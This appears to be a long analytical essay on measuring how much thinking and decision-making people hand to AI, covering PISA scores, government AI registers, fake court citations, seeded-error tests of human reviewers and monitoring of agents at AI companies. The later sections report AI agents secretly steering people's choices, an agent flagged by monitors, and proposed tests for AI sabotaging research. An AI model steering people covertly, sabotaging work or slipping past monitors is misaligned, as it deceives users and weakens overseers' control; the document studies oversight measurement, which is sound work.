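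The figure that has attracted the most attention compares individual pupils. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never draft written assignments with AI averaged 509 in science, while those who do so daily or almost daily averaged 481. The 28-point gap is large, but weaker pupils have more reason to get help with their writing, and a single survey can't show whether the AI use or the low scores came first.

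The steady science average limits how much of the gap AI could have caused. If daily drafting lowered each pupil's score by 28 points and nothing else raised scores, no more than about one pupil in nine could have been doing it, because the average fell by only 3 points (3/28 is about 11%). Pupils also report their own AI use, and Sánchez Vera says more generally in *Reacción a "Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report"* that PISA's questions on technology largely collect perceptions and don't observe what happens in classrooms.

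How pupils use AI also seems to matter. Among frequent users, those who used it to help them learn and had lessons in judging AI-generated information tended to do better than those without such guidance. But schools that offer these lessons may also be better in other ways.

### Scores with AI and scores without it

Some governments may come to see tests without AI as unrealistic, since pupils will have AI in their future jobs. The OECD plans to use simulated online tools to test media and AI literacy in PISA's 2029 round. Skills such as noticing that a chatbot's source doesn't support its answer are worth measuring, but they are different from reading or mathematics. A country's pupils could get better at using AI while getting worse at working without it.

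PISA 2025 already shows that some pupils can solve problems with a supportive tool but lack basic skills. It included a new test of computational problem-solving, in which pupils write simple programs and build models on screen, and can use feedback and resources as they go. Scores on this test have a correlation of 0.69 with reading and 0.75 with mathematics, compared with 0.88 between mathematics and science. Almost two-thirds of pupils in OECD countries reached the relevant level on the test, but only half reached it and also had basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. Roughly one pupil in seven therefore reached it without basic proficiency in at least one of those subjects. The OECD will publish the full results of its wider assessment of learning with digital tools in May 2027.

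If a test lets pupils use AI, it should report their scores with AI separately from their scores without it. Suppose a country's reading average falls from 480 to 465 without AI and rises from 540 to 570 with it. A single score that averaged the two would rise from 510 to 517.5, hiding the 15-point fall in unaided reading.

PISA could easily collect scores with and without AI, because it already assigns test forms to pupils at random. It could give a random half of pupils an AI assistant for one section while the others worked alone, and the two halves would be equally able on average.

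The score without AI could continue the existing trend. The score with AI would be hard to compare over time, because the assistant would improve between rounds and measurement invariance would fail. Researchers could give some pupils the old assistant and others the current one to separate changes in pupils from changes in the software, though pupils used to newer tools may be clumsy with an old one. The questions would also have to change, because current AI models can answer nearly anything in a school reading test and most assisted pupils would get almost full marks. To learn anything about the pupils, testers would need tasks where the AI lacks information or where the pupil has to decide what to ask for.

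### A growth chart for thinking

In May 2026 Brookings published a proposal to track what the leader of its AI and education task force calls "cognitive stunting". The idea is that children who have AI suggest ideas, write and solve problems for them may never develop skills that adults had before they started offloading. This is different from cognitive decline, which means losing an ability one had. The proposal is modelled on the growth charts that American paediatricians have used since 1977 to compare children's height and weight with age norms. A low reading is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis.

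Under the proposal, Congress would look into whether a definition of stunting, a measurement framework and a reporting process are feasible. The proposal lists existing tools that might be used. One is the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with age norms from the US National Institutes of Health. Another is the ABCD study, which follows over 10,000 adolescents.

Studies that follow the same children can show whether a particular child fell behind, which PISA can't do because it tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time. The ABCD study is especially useful because it recruited its participants at age nine or ten, between 2016 and 2018, so it has results from before chatbots. But these participants had finished most of their schooling before AI use became common, so the study provides little evidence about children who are learning to write now.

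The comparison with height has problems because thinking has no equivalent single measure. Height doesn't depend on effort or on how a question is phrased, and doctors agree on what it is. The Toolbox tests abilities such as memory, attention and vocabulary. AI could leave all of these unaffected while pupils failed to learn how to build an argument, and every child's chart would still look normal.

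Detecting a decline in a whole generation would also require keeping the test norms from before 2022. Children count as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the reference median for their age. On a thinking test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the equivalent cut-off is 70, and about 2.3% of children would normally score below it. If the average fell by 3 points, the share would rise to 3.6%. But if the publishers updated the norms to match the lower average, the share would go back to 2.3%.

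The word "stunting" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Physical stunting can do lasting harm, but few experiments on AI and learning have followed people for more than a few weeks. The proposal relies partly on a survey correlation between AI use and critical thinking, and on brain recordings of people writing essays. Neither study followed children as they developed. The proposal does acknowledge that narrow, teacher-directed uses of AI can help children learn, and that social media, inactivity and lack of sleep could cause the same symptoms. A neutral programme that recorded children's skills and their AI use would be worth having even if it found no stunting.

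### Finding out late

PISA ran every three years, apart from a pandemic delay, but has now moved to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive, so the next rounds are due in 2029, 2033 and 2037. The 2025 results came out in September 2026, so a loss that begins just after one round could go unreported for five years or more.

Small losses take even longer to detect. Suppose that from 2025 AI lowers 15-year-olds' scores by one point a year. If a country's trend has a standard error of 6 points, a change must be about 12 points before we can be reasonably sure it is real. The loss would reach that size in 2037, with results published in 2038. Even then, the chance of detecting it would be only about even, because random error could push the measured fall below 12 points. For the OECD average, with a standard error of perhaps 2 points, a 4-point loss might show up in the 2029 round. Working out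 whether AI had caused the loss would take longer.

PISA also will not test pupils who have had chatbots around for their whole time at school until 2033. The pupils who take it that year were about five when ChatGPT came out. PIAAC, which tests adults, has run two cycles about ten years apart, so on the same schedule its next results would come in the early 2030s.

The OECD could detect a decline sooner by testing a quarter of the usual sample each year instead of the whole sample every four years, reusing the same questions to keep the linking error small. The sampling error for a single country would roughly double, to 6 or 7 points, which is too large for a yearly national figure. But the average across 35 countries would have a sampling error of about one point, precise enough to show a change of direction while pupils from the affected years were still at school.

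## Counting where institutions use AI to decide

School tests measure what people can still do alone, but people can keep a skill and still stop making the decisions themselves, as the translator did in the year she clicked "accept" on everything. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and one could track the same for courts, hospitals and ministries. Nobody publishes such a figure. Researchers instead have lists of AI systems, surveys of professionals, and mistakes that somebody caught.

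An institution may list an AI system, use it, let it influence decisions, and finally let it settle them. Suppose a town council buys software that scores housing-benefit claims for risk of fraud, and lists the software in a public register. Staff may never use it. If they do, the score may influence a decision, for example by moving a claim to the top of the pile for investigation. The software settles the decision if payments stop automatically above some score, or if the officer always follows it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that an officer with too many cases can end up endorsing whatever the machine proposes, so an officer's signature doesn't prove that the officer made the decision.

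Registers cover the first step and sometimes record whether a system is in operation. Surveys of professionals cover the second. Invented court citations and AI-written peer reviews are evidence of the third, because AI output reached a document that decision-makers read. Some company questionnaires ask about the fourth, but the answers depend on what the company believes about itself.

### Public registers

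The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require governments to list their AI systems. The United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish registers, but their rules differ widely.

| Register | Latest count | What belongs in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | 3,611 uses, 2025 | Nearly all AI uses, from planned to retired | Defence, intelligence and most research; agencies may group everyday office uses |
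| Dutch algorithm register | 1,450 algorithms, June 2026 | High-risk AI and "impactful" algorithms first; others welcome | Whatever an organisation hasn't got round to; there is no legal duty |
| UK transparency records | 125 records, April 2026 | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, or deal with the public directly | Internal tools and officials' own use of chatbots |

The American count comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which collects a list of AI uses from each agency every year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the total grew by 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69% for the same year, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. The 2024 totals probably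 differ because agencies added entries after the first count.

Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started listing research projects it used to leave out. Excluding NASA from both years lowers Brookings' growth figure from 69% to about 50%.

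A listed system may also not be running. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, and about 9% of the entries were for retired systems.

Undercounting is probably the larger problem. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an official has a chatbot summarise a long report before ruling on a case, that use may therefore appear only as part of a single line for the whole agency, unless the agency classes it as high-impact.

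The high-impact label comes closer than any other part of the inventory to showing who decides. Agencies must apply it when AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. The previous test, under President Biden, was broader and covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory (445 uses), and uses flagged under the older test made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory (351 uses).

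Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by name and found that agencies had removed the label from 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of these, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that when AI informs a person, it can be very hard to tell whether it is the principal basis for the decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Her distinction matters because an indicator of delegation needs to include the cases where a person signs what the AI recommends, and an agency can exclude those cases on the grounds that a person signed.

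The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

The Dutch register is broader in that it also includes algorithms that aren't AI. One entry is a decision tree, a fixed set of rules, that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. The total had grown by 40% in eleven months, but much of that growth is probably backlog. According to a parliamentary paper on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch tax office had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35. Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register but published nothing.

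Nobody knows how many algorithms are missing from the register, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (December 2024) estimated that 2% of all impactful government algorithms had been published. The register has grown since, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the register to have been nearly complete at the time.

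The British rules come closer to the third step. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that assist, supplement or fully automate a decision affecting the public. It covers a tool that summarises responses to a government consultation, but not a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting. The definition avoids the American loophole, but it puts tools that help with a decision in the same category as tools that make it.

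The number of British records mostly tracks compliance with the standard. Computer Weekly reports that there were seven in March 2024, when only eight of 32 public bodies told the National Audit Office that they always or usually followed it. There were over 70 by May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, a later article on the OECD's AI site, gives the number as 125. That is an eighteenfold rise in two years, probably much faster than the growth in the government's use of algorithms. Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, says it now has a full picture because departments have published records for every tool in scope. But the claim covers only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excludes the many public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

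The gaps exist partly because departments face no penalty for failing to register a tool. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British system with the Chinese one, which requires companies to register public-facing AI services before launching them. China's register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. It is probably much more complete than Britain's, but it lists products that companies offer to the public and doesn't show where officials use AI to decide.

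### Ten systems and a million decisions

Even a complete register would only count systems, and systems differ greatly in how much they decide. For example, a social security agency might have ten AI systems and make a million decisions a year, worth £1 billion in total, but the register wouldn't show how many of those decisions the systems made or how much money was involved in them.

Two of the systems decide cases without an official. One renews 600,000 bus passes worth £20 each, and the other approves 100,000 heating grants of £80. A third recommends the amounts of 50,000 disability pensions, which average £12,000, and an official signs each one. The other seven only transcribe calls, sort mail and do similar tasks, while officials decide the remaining 250,000 cases.

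| | Systems | Decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles the case alone | 2 | 700,000 | £20 million |
| AI recommends, an official signs | 1 | 50,000 | £600 million |
| Officials decide, AI does chores | 7 | 250,000 | £380 million |
| **Share AI settles alone** | **20%** | **70%** | **2%** |
| **Share AI settles or recommends** | **30%** | **75%** | **62%** |

The share of decisions that AI settles alone is 20%, 70% or 2%, depending on what one counts. Someone worried about how often citizens meet a machine instead of an official would want the 70%. Someone worried about who controls public spending would want the 2%, which looks reassuring until one includes the pensions. How much AI decides at this agency depends mainly on whether the officials who sign the pensions actually think about them, and none of the three columns can show that. (Money is also a poor measure for decisions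 such as visa refusals, which matter a great deal and cost the agency almost nothing.)

### Asking doctors, judges and officials

Surveys can show whether professionals use AI and sometimes what they use it for. The American Medical Association found that 66% of the doctors it surveyed used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis, and more used it for paperwork such as visit notes. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of judges, lawyers and other people working in justice systems said they had used AI tools for work. The same year, a survey of 938 British public-service workers by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that 22% used generative AI themselves and 45% knew of its use in their area.

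These figures are now out of date, and current use is surely higher. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a summer 2026 survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse, in which 96% of summer associates (students working at law firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. But a judge who asks a chatbot to fix her grammar and one who asks it who should win would both count as users. The doctors' survey is more useful because it separates paperwork from diagnosis. A good survey of judges would ask whether they had used AI to summarise evidence, draft reasons or reach a result.

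### Peer reviews

Peer review is one of the few institutional decisions for which researchers can examine large numbers of written judgments. Experts review each paper submitted to a conference, and the organisers use their reports to accept or reject it. Liang and colleagues first used their word-counting method on reviews from four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In November 2025, Pangram ran its detector on the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as fully AI-generated.

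The two results don't show a trend, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of whole reviews. Neither method distinguishes reviewers who had AI write up their rough notes from reviewers who copied the AI's verdict.

Still, the 21% can be used to estimate how many of these decisions AI text could have influenced. ICLR papers got about four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴), but only about 0.2% would have had all their reviews generated by AI (0.21⁴). On those assumptions, AI-written reviews could influence most decisions at the conference but would rarely be the only advice the organisers had.

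### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected similar decisions from around the world. According to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), the collection includes a case only if a legal decision confirms that someone presented content invented by AI.

The list had 116 cases in May 2025, 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill AI, a legal software company, 2026). It grew by about 2.7 cases a day from May to late December 2025 and has grown by about 5.2 a day since. In Britain, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September. By 28 October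 the same tracker was titled *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

Each case is unusually good evidence of delegation. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can't have read it, and the client's claim may have depended on it. (The judge still settles the dispute, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that at least one judge has cited fake cases too.)

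The total is much weaker evidence, because it is the product of three things:

**recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation that nobody checked × share of those that a court notices and writes about**

Suppose people write 100,000 court filings with AI in a year, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts record a tenth of those, or 100 cases. If courts record 200 cases the next year, people may have used AI for twice as many filings or checked their work half as well, or courts may have recorded twice the share of invented citations. In the last case, people have handed over no more thinking than before.

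AI use among summer associates rose from 80% to 96%, far short of doubling. But about 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. The sources that track the cases don't measure how many of these people use AI, and their use could easily have doubled.

It is unclear whether people check less. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. This suggests checking hasn't improved much, but doesn't show that it has got worse. AI models have also changed, and a model that invents fewer cases would lower the count even if people checked nothing.

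Detection has almost certainly improved. Judges now know what to look for, and Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. Charlotin has built an automatic citation checker and invites readers to send him cases he has missed. The number of recorded cases also depends on who is counting. In early June 2026, Charlotin had recorded 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions. Even for errors that courts had written about, the highest count was about a third above the lowest.

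Researchers could avoid relying on judges to notice errors by drawing 10,000 random filings from each year since 2019 and running the same citation checker on all of them. The filings from before ChatGPT would show how often ordinary typing mistakes look like invented cases. If the share of filings flagged for invented cases then rose from, say, 0.2% to 0.6%, a change in judges' alertness could not explain it. Researchers would still need usage data to tell whether people were using AI more or checking its output less carefully.

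In the longer run, this indicator will probably understate delegation instead. A lawyer who files an AI's argument unread isn't counted if the citations are real. If AI models stopped inventing citations next year and lawyers responded by giving up checking altogether, delegation would be at its highest, but the count of new cases would drop to nearly zero. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client, which are much harder to count than invented citations.

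### Scoring companies

Companies make far more decisions than courts and publish much less about them. One way to compare companies is to rate each on a scale, as *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) does for investors and managers, who want to know how far a firm is from the best use of AI in its industry.

Barr gives each company six scores from 0 to 10 and averages them. One, the Decision Automation Rate, covers recurring decisions such as approving loans or setting prices. A company scores 1 if people make all of these decisions, 3 if AI assists with fewer than 10%, 5 if AI recommends 20% to 40%, and 9 if more than 60% are fully automated, with people handling exceptions. Scorers can give intermediate scores when the evidence falls between two descriptions. The framework includes a 25-question survey and a spreadsheet for self-assessment.

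In effect, a manager rating her own company has to list its recurring decisions, estimate what AI does in each, and choose the closest description. The first problem is that the list can count decisions without weighing the money involved. If she managed the social security agency, she could report 70% of decisions as fully automated and choose a 9, though those decisions covered only 2% of the money.

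The scale also changes what it measures as it goes up, from decisions AI assists to decisions it recommends to decisions it makes. Suppose AI recommends an outcome for every claim at an insurer and a person decides each one. The insurer is well above the description for 5 but doesn't fit the one for 9, because none of its decisions are automated. One scorer might reasonably give it a 6 and another an 8. That changes the average of the six scores by only a third of a point, which is tolerable for an investor. But someone who wants to know whether people still decide needs to distinguish AI recommendations from AI decisions.

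Barr acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether different scorers would agree. He scored 14 companies himself from public documents, such as financial filings and earnings calls, in which companies have reason to sound advanced. A company answering a regulator might prefer to sound cautious and choose a lower band for the same practices. Barr finds that the overall index correlates with later growth in profit margins across ten firms (rank correlation 0.82). But that correlation could appear even if the decision score were wrong for every firm, because the other five scores could produce it.

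Counting would be better than rating. Many of these decisions already pass through software, which could record whether AI made a recommendation, what it recommended, the final outcome and the amount of money at stake. A company could then report separate shares for recommended and automated decisions, and an auditor could check them against a sample of cases. These records could show that an official approved 98 of 100 recommendations, but not whether she agreed with them or approved them without looking.

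## Testing whether the human reviewer still decides

On paper, the officials who sign disability pensions at the social security agency control £600 million a year. The software recommends an amount, and an official approves or changes it. Three numbers can help show how much the officials decide. The override rate is the fraction of the AI's recommendations that they change or reject. Review time is how long they spend on each case. A seeded-error test measures how many known errors they catch when these are planted among their real cases. The agency could get override rates and review times from its software's records, but would struggle to interpret either without planted errors.

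### Two officials who change 2% of cases

Suppose Ines and Tom each review an AI's decisions on 5,000 pension claims a year and change 100 of them, an override rate of 2%. Ines handles simple claims, where the AI gets 2% wrong, and she catches every error. Tom handles complicated claims, where the AI gets 10% wrong, and he catches one error in five.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
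| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Recommendations changed | 100 | 100 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Wrong pensions approved | 0 | 400 |
| **Planted errors caught, out of 50** | **50** | **10** |

The agency doesn't know how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so it can't tell from a 2% override rate whether the AI is good or the official is inattentive. It could find out by planting 50 errors among each official's cases. Ines should catch all 50 and Tom about 10.

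The arithmetic is the same as for detectors of AI text, with the official as the detector:

**override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − AI's error rate) × share of correct recommendations changed**

Tom's override rate is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0, or 2%. Once a seeded-error test has shown that he catches a fifth of errors and leaves correct recommendations alone, the agency can estimate the AI's error rate on his cases by dividing his override rate by his catch rate (0.02 / 0.20 = 10%).

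A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If a new version of the software cuts the errors in Tom's cases from 10% to 2%, his override rate drops from 2% to 0.4%, even though he reviews them just as carefully as before.

A high override rate does not prove that officials are thinking, either. An official who wants to look diligent could change one recommendation in five at random. She would catch about 20% of the planted errors, the same as Tom, but she would also wrongly change about 20% of the correct recommendations. The test therefore has to compare how often officials reject planted errors with how often they reject recommendations known to be correct.

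Small tests give imprecise scores. An official who catches 40 of 50 planted errors scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell Ines from Tom but not to rank a whole office. Even a perfect score can mislead, since an official who misses one error in ten still has a 4% chance of catching every error in a 30-error test.

The score also depends on which errors the testers plant. Nearly anyone would notice a pension with an extra zero, and few would notice that the software had applied last year's disability categories. The agency could copy its planted errors from mistakes that claimants had exposed on appeal, though this would leave out the kinds of mistake that claimants don't notice either. (It would also have to pull the planted cases out again before anyone got paid.)

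### How long a signature takes

Suppose a typical pension file is 12 pages long, or about 4,800 words, and takes 20 minutes to read. If the software's log shows that Tom opened a file and approved it 40 seconds later, he didn't read it. A long review time is poor evidence that he did, though, because a file can stay open on the screen over lunch.

Average review time is weak evidence of how carefully a reviewer considers cases. An official who spends 30 seconds on each of nine cases and 55 minutes on the tenth averages about six minutes. She may be neglecting her work, or she may be skimming the routine cases to make time for the one that needs it. Planting errors in the cases would help distinguish these possibilities. If she catches most of the errors, she is choosing well where to look.

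Sometimes the workload alone shows that reviewers can't be reading everything. A full-time official works about 1,600 hours a year, so one who decides 5,000 cases has about 19 minutes for each, slightly less than it takes to read the file once. Pistillo and colleagues write in their Apollo Research report on AI companies that when AI produces more work than people can review, the reviewers either approve it without much thought or hand the reviewing to another AI.

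### Fake weapons on the X-ray screen

US regulators already require seeded-error tests in other fields, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose true results are hidden from them, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

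These tests probably overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Regular tests also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, because an official who knows that one file in a hundred is planted has to read every file with some care. The agency would then get better reviewing as well as a measurement, but the measurement would describe its officials only while the tests continued.

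Airport screeners and laboratories are also easier to test than many reviewers because their cases have right answers. A bag, for example, either contains a gun or doesn't. Pension rules mostly produce a right answer too. But when an AI recommends which of two clinics a health board should close, testers can plant only definite flaws, such as a cost estimate that leaves out the staff. Even if the board spots the flaw, that doesn't show it would have chosen the same clinic without the AI.

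One recent trial came closer to measuring that kind of influence. Researchers secretly assigned AI agents to favour a particular option, and people working with them chose that option 86% of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. How worrying this is depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without an agent. If they would have done so 80% of the time, the agents changed few of their choices.

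### When someone notices and nothing happens

Krueger's proposed test of human overseers is also a seeded-error test. As the commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objected, the test can't detect when an institution responds too slowly to a correct alarm or ignores it for fear of liability.

Suppose a reviewer, Ines, notices and reports that the software has been using the wrong formula for widows' pensions since March. The agency's lawyers realise that admitting the mistake would mean recalculating 9,000 pensions, and they ask for a second opinion, then a third. Ines would get full marks on a seeded-error test, which measures whether reviewers catch planted mistakes, but the agency would still be paying the wrong amounts.

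Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies time the whole process from an AI agent's mistake to its correction. Their measure adds the time from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. A measure that ended when the review began would have recorded at most 18 minutes.

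An institution could also run drills, sending a realistic false alarm through the organisation and timing the response. This would expose slow procedures but would be less good at exposing fear of liability, because nobody is liable for an invented mistake. Evidence of that fear has to come from the dates on which the institution learned of real errors and fixed them.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

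The most detailed published figures on human review come from AI companies, where agents already do much of the programming and research. Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours for every employee hour at Anthropic. That ratio leaves out agents that run by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. In Anthropic's research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday in November.

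These ratios matter for oversight because checking takes time. If an hour of an agent's work takes six minutes to check, an employee would spend 36 minutes of every hour checking at a ratio of six to one. At 19 to one, checking would take 114 minutes for every hour she worked, so people would have to check faster, check less or let AI do some of the checking.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents write. For non-technical employees alone, it would take half the working week. The estimate starts from the average number of tokens (word fragments) that agents produce per session, according to Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). Converting tokens into hours also requires assuming a reading speed. The result is only a rough guide to how long proper review would take, because people don't need to read everything an agent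 writes on the way to an answer, but judging an argument takes longer than reading it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

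The 80% could be a good sign for human control, since it means that agents stop and ask, but they may be stopping for trivial permissions or waiting while the employee attends to five other agents. A drop next year could mean that people are answering faster or that the company is letting agents go ahead without asking. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

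Engineers' commits rose fivefold in six months, and The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's output. If reviewers used to spend 20 minutes on each commit and total review time stayed the same, they would now have four. Yet the study found no difference between agents' code and people's code in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. That is reassuring if engineers eventually notice most bad code, but a low reversal rate, like a low override rate, can also mean that nobody had time to find the mistakes.

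### What it means for AI to "lead"

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, based on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct course and approve the results. At the next level down, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of work under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces. Over 90% of the work is at "AI collaborates" or above. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured.

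In 26% of the work, then, people mainly supervise and approve, like the pension officials. That figure doesn't include how often they reject what Claude proposes. With that rate, outsiders could judge much better who decides, especially if they also had results from a seeded-error test.

The average can also hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. In the second case, two lines of research have people only approving results. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to identify any line of research that AI leads from beginning to end.

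In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they could fully delegate between 0 and 20% of their work (Anthropic, 2025). This earlier figure isn't a baseline for the 26%, because it covers work that staff thought they could hand over completely, whereas people still supervise work at the "AI leads" level.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic also uses AI monitors to look for harmful behaviour by its agents, and people review some of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues combined the company's published figures to estimate how much of the agents' activity people review.

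| Each week, on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of agents' work (estimate) | 50 to 100 million |
| Transcripts that AI monitors flag | about 100,000 |
| Transcripts that people review | about 50 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one to two in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply between 50 and 100 million transcripts. People review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million overall. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of its internal coding agents went to people for review.

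Those shares cover only specialised safety review. Employees also see a good deal of what their own agents do, and engineers still review code, so people at Anthropic look at more than a millionth of what agents produce.

Reading more transcripts at random wouldn't help much either. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem, a person who read 50 random ones each week would expect to find a problem about every four years. At this volume, reviewers need some automatic way of choosing what to read.

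The weakness is that the people depend on the choice. Before they see anything, AI filters the flags and summarises transcripts, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review. Companies have let outsiders plant failures to test the monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. (Apollo Research, which published the estimate, ran some of the monitor tests, so it has some interest in recommending more of them.)

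Testing only the reviewers would still overstate how well the system catches flaws. Suppose testers plant 1,000 flaws in agents' work. The monitors flag 900 of them, the automatic filter passes half of those to the reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 80% of these 450. The reviewers score 80%, but the company has caught only 360 flaws and missed 64%. Even with perfect reviewers, it would have missed 55%. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of planted flaws that monitors and reviewers together miss.

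They also warn about sudden surges. If one incident set off 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. The company would surely review faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to keep up with agents that were still running.

### Twenty-one measures

Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures for AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen, organised around the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Better AI tools could narrow this gap by helping people find errors, but it could widen if agents produce work faster than anyone can check it, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise mistakes.

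| What the measures track | Pistillo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work AI does or could do | Level of automation for each type of task | AI's scores on research tasks; scores of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; yearly savings in computing power; staff's own accounts of AI use and productivity; number and performance of researchers; division of computing power between activities; computing's share of research spending |
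| What AI may decide | Computing power and tools that agents can use as they choose; decisions reserved for people; cases in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of actions that AI may take with and without approval |
| How well people check | Planted flaws that get past both monitors and people; time from an agent's action to the remedy; planted bad proposals that people reject | Tests of whether oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage research; how researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it |
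| How much checking AI needs | | Tests for misaligned behaviour; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

Measuring defects by level of review looks the most informative, because it would show whether review does any good. But companies probably review risky work most closely. If closely reviewed code and barely reviewed code both have a 2% defect rate, review may be useless, or it may have brought difficult code down to the defect rate of easy code. A company could find out by choosing some routine changes at random for closer review. Chan and colleagues rate the defect measure as the most laborious oversight measure, and suggest that companies start with staff surveys on high-stakes decisions, records of researchers' time and lists of what AI may do.

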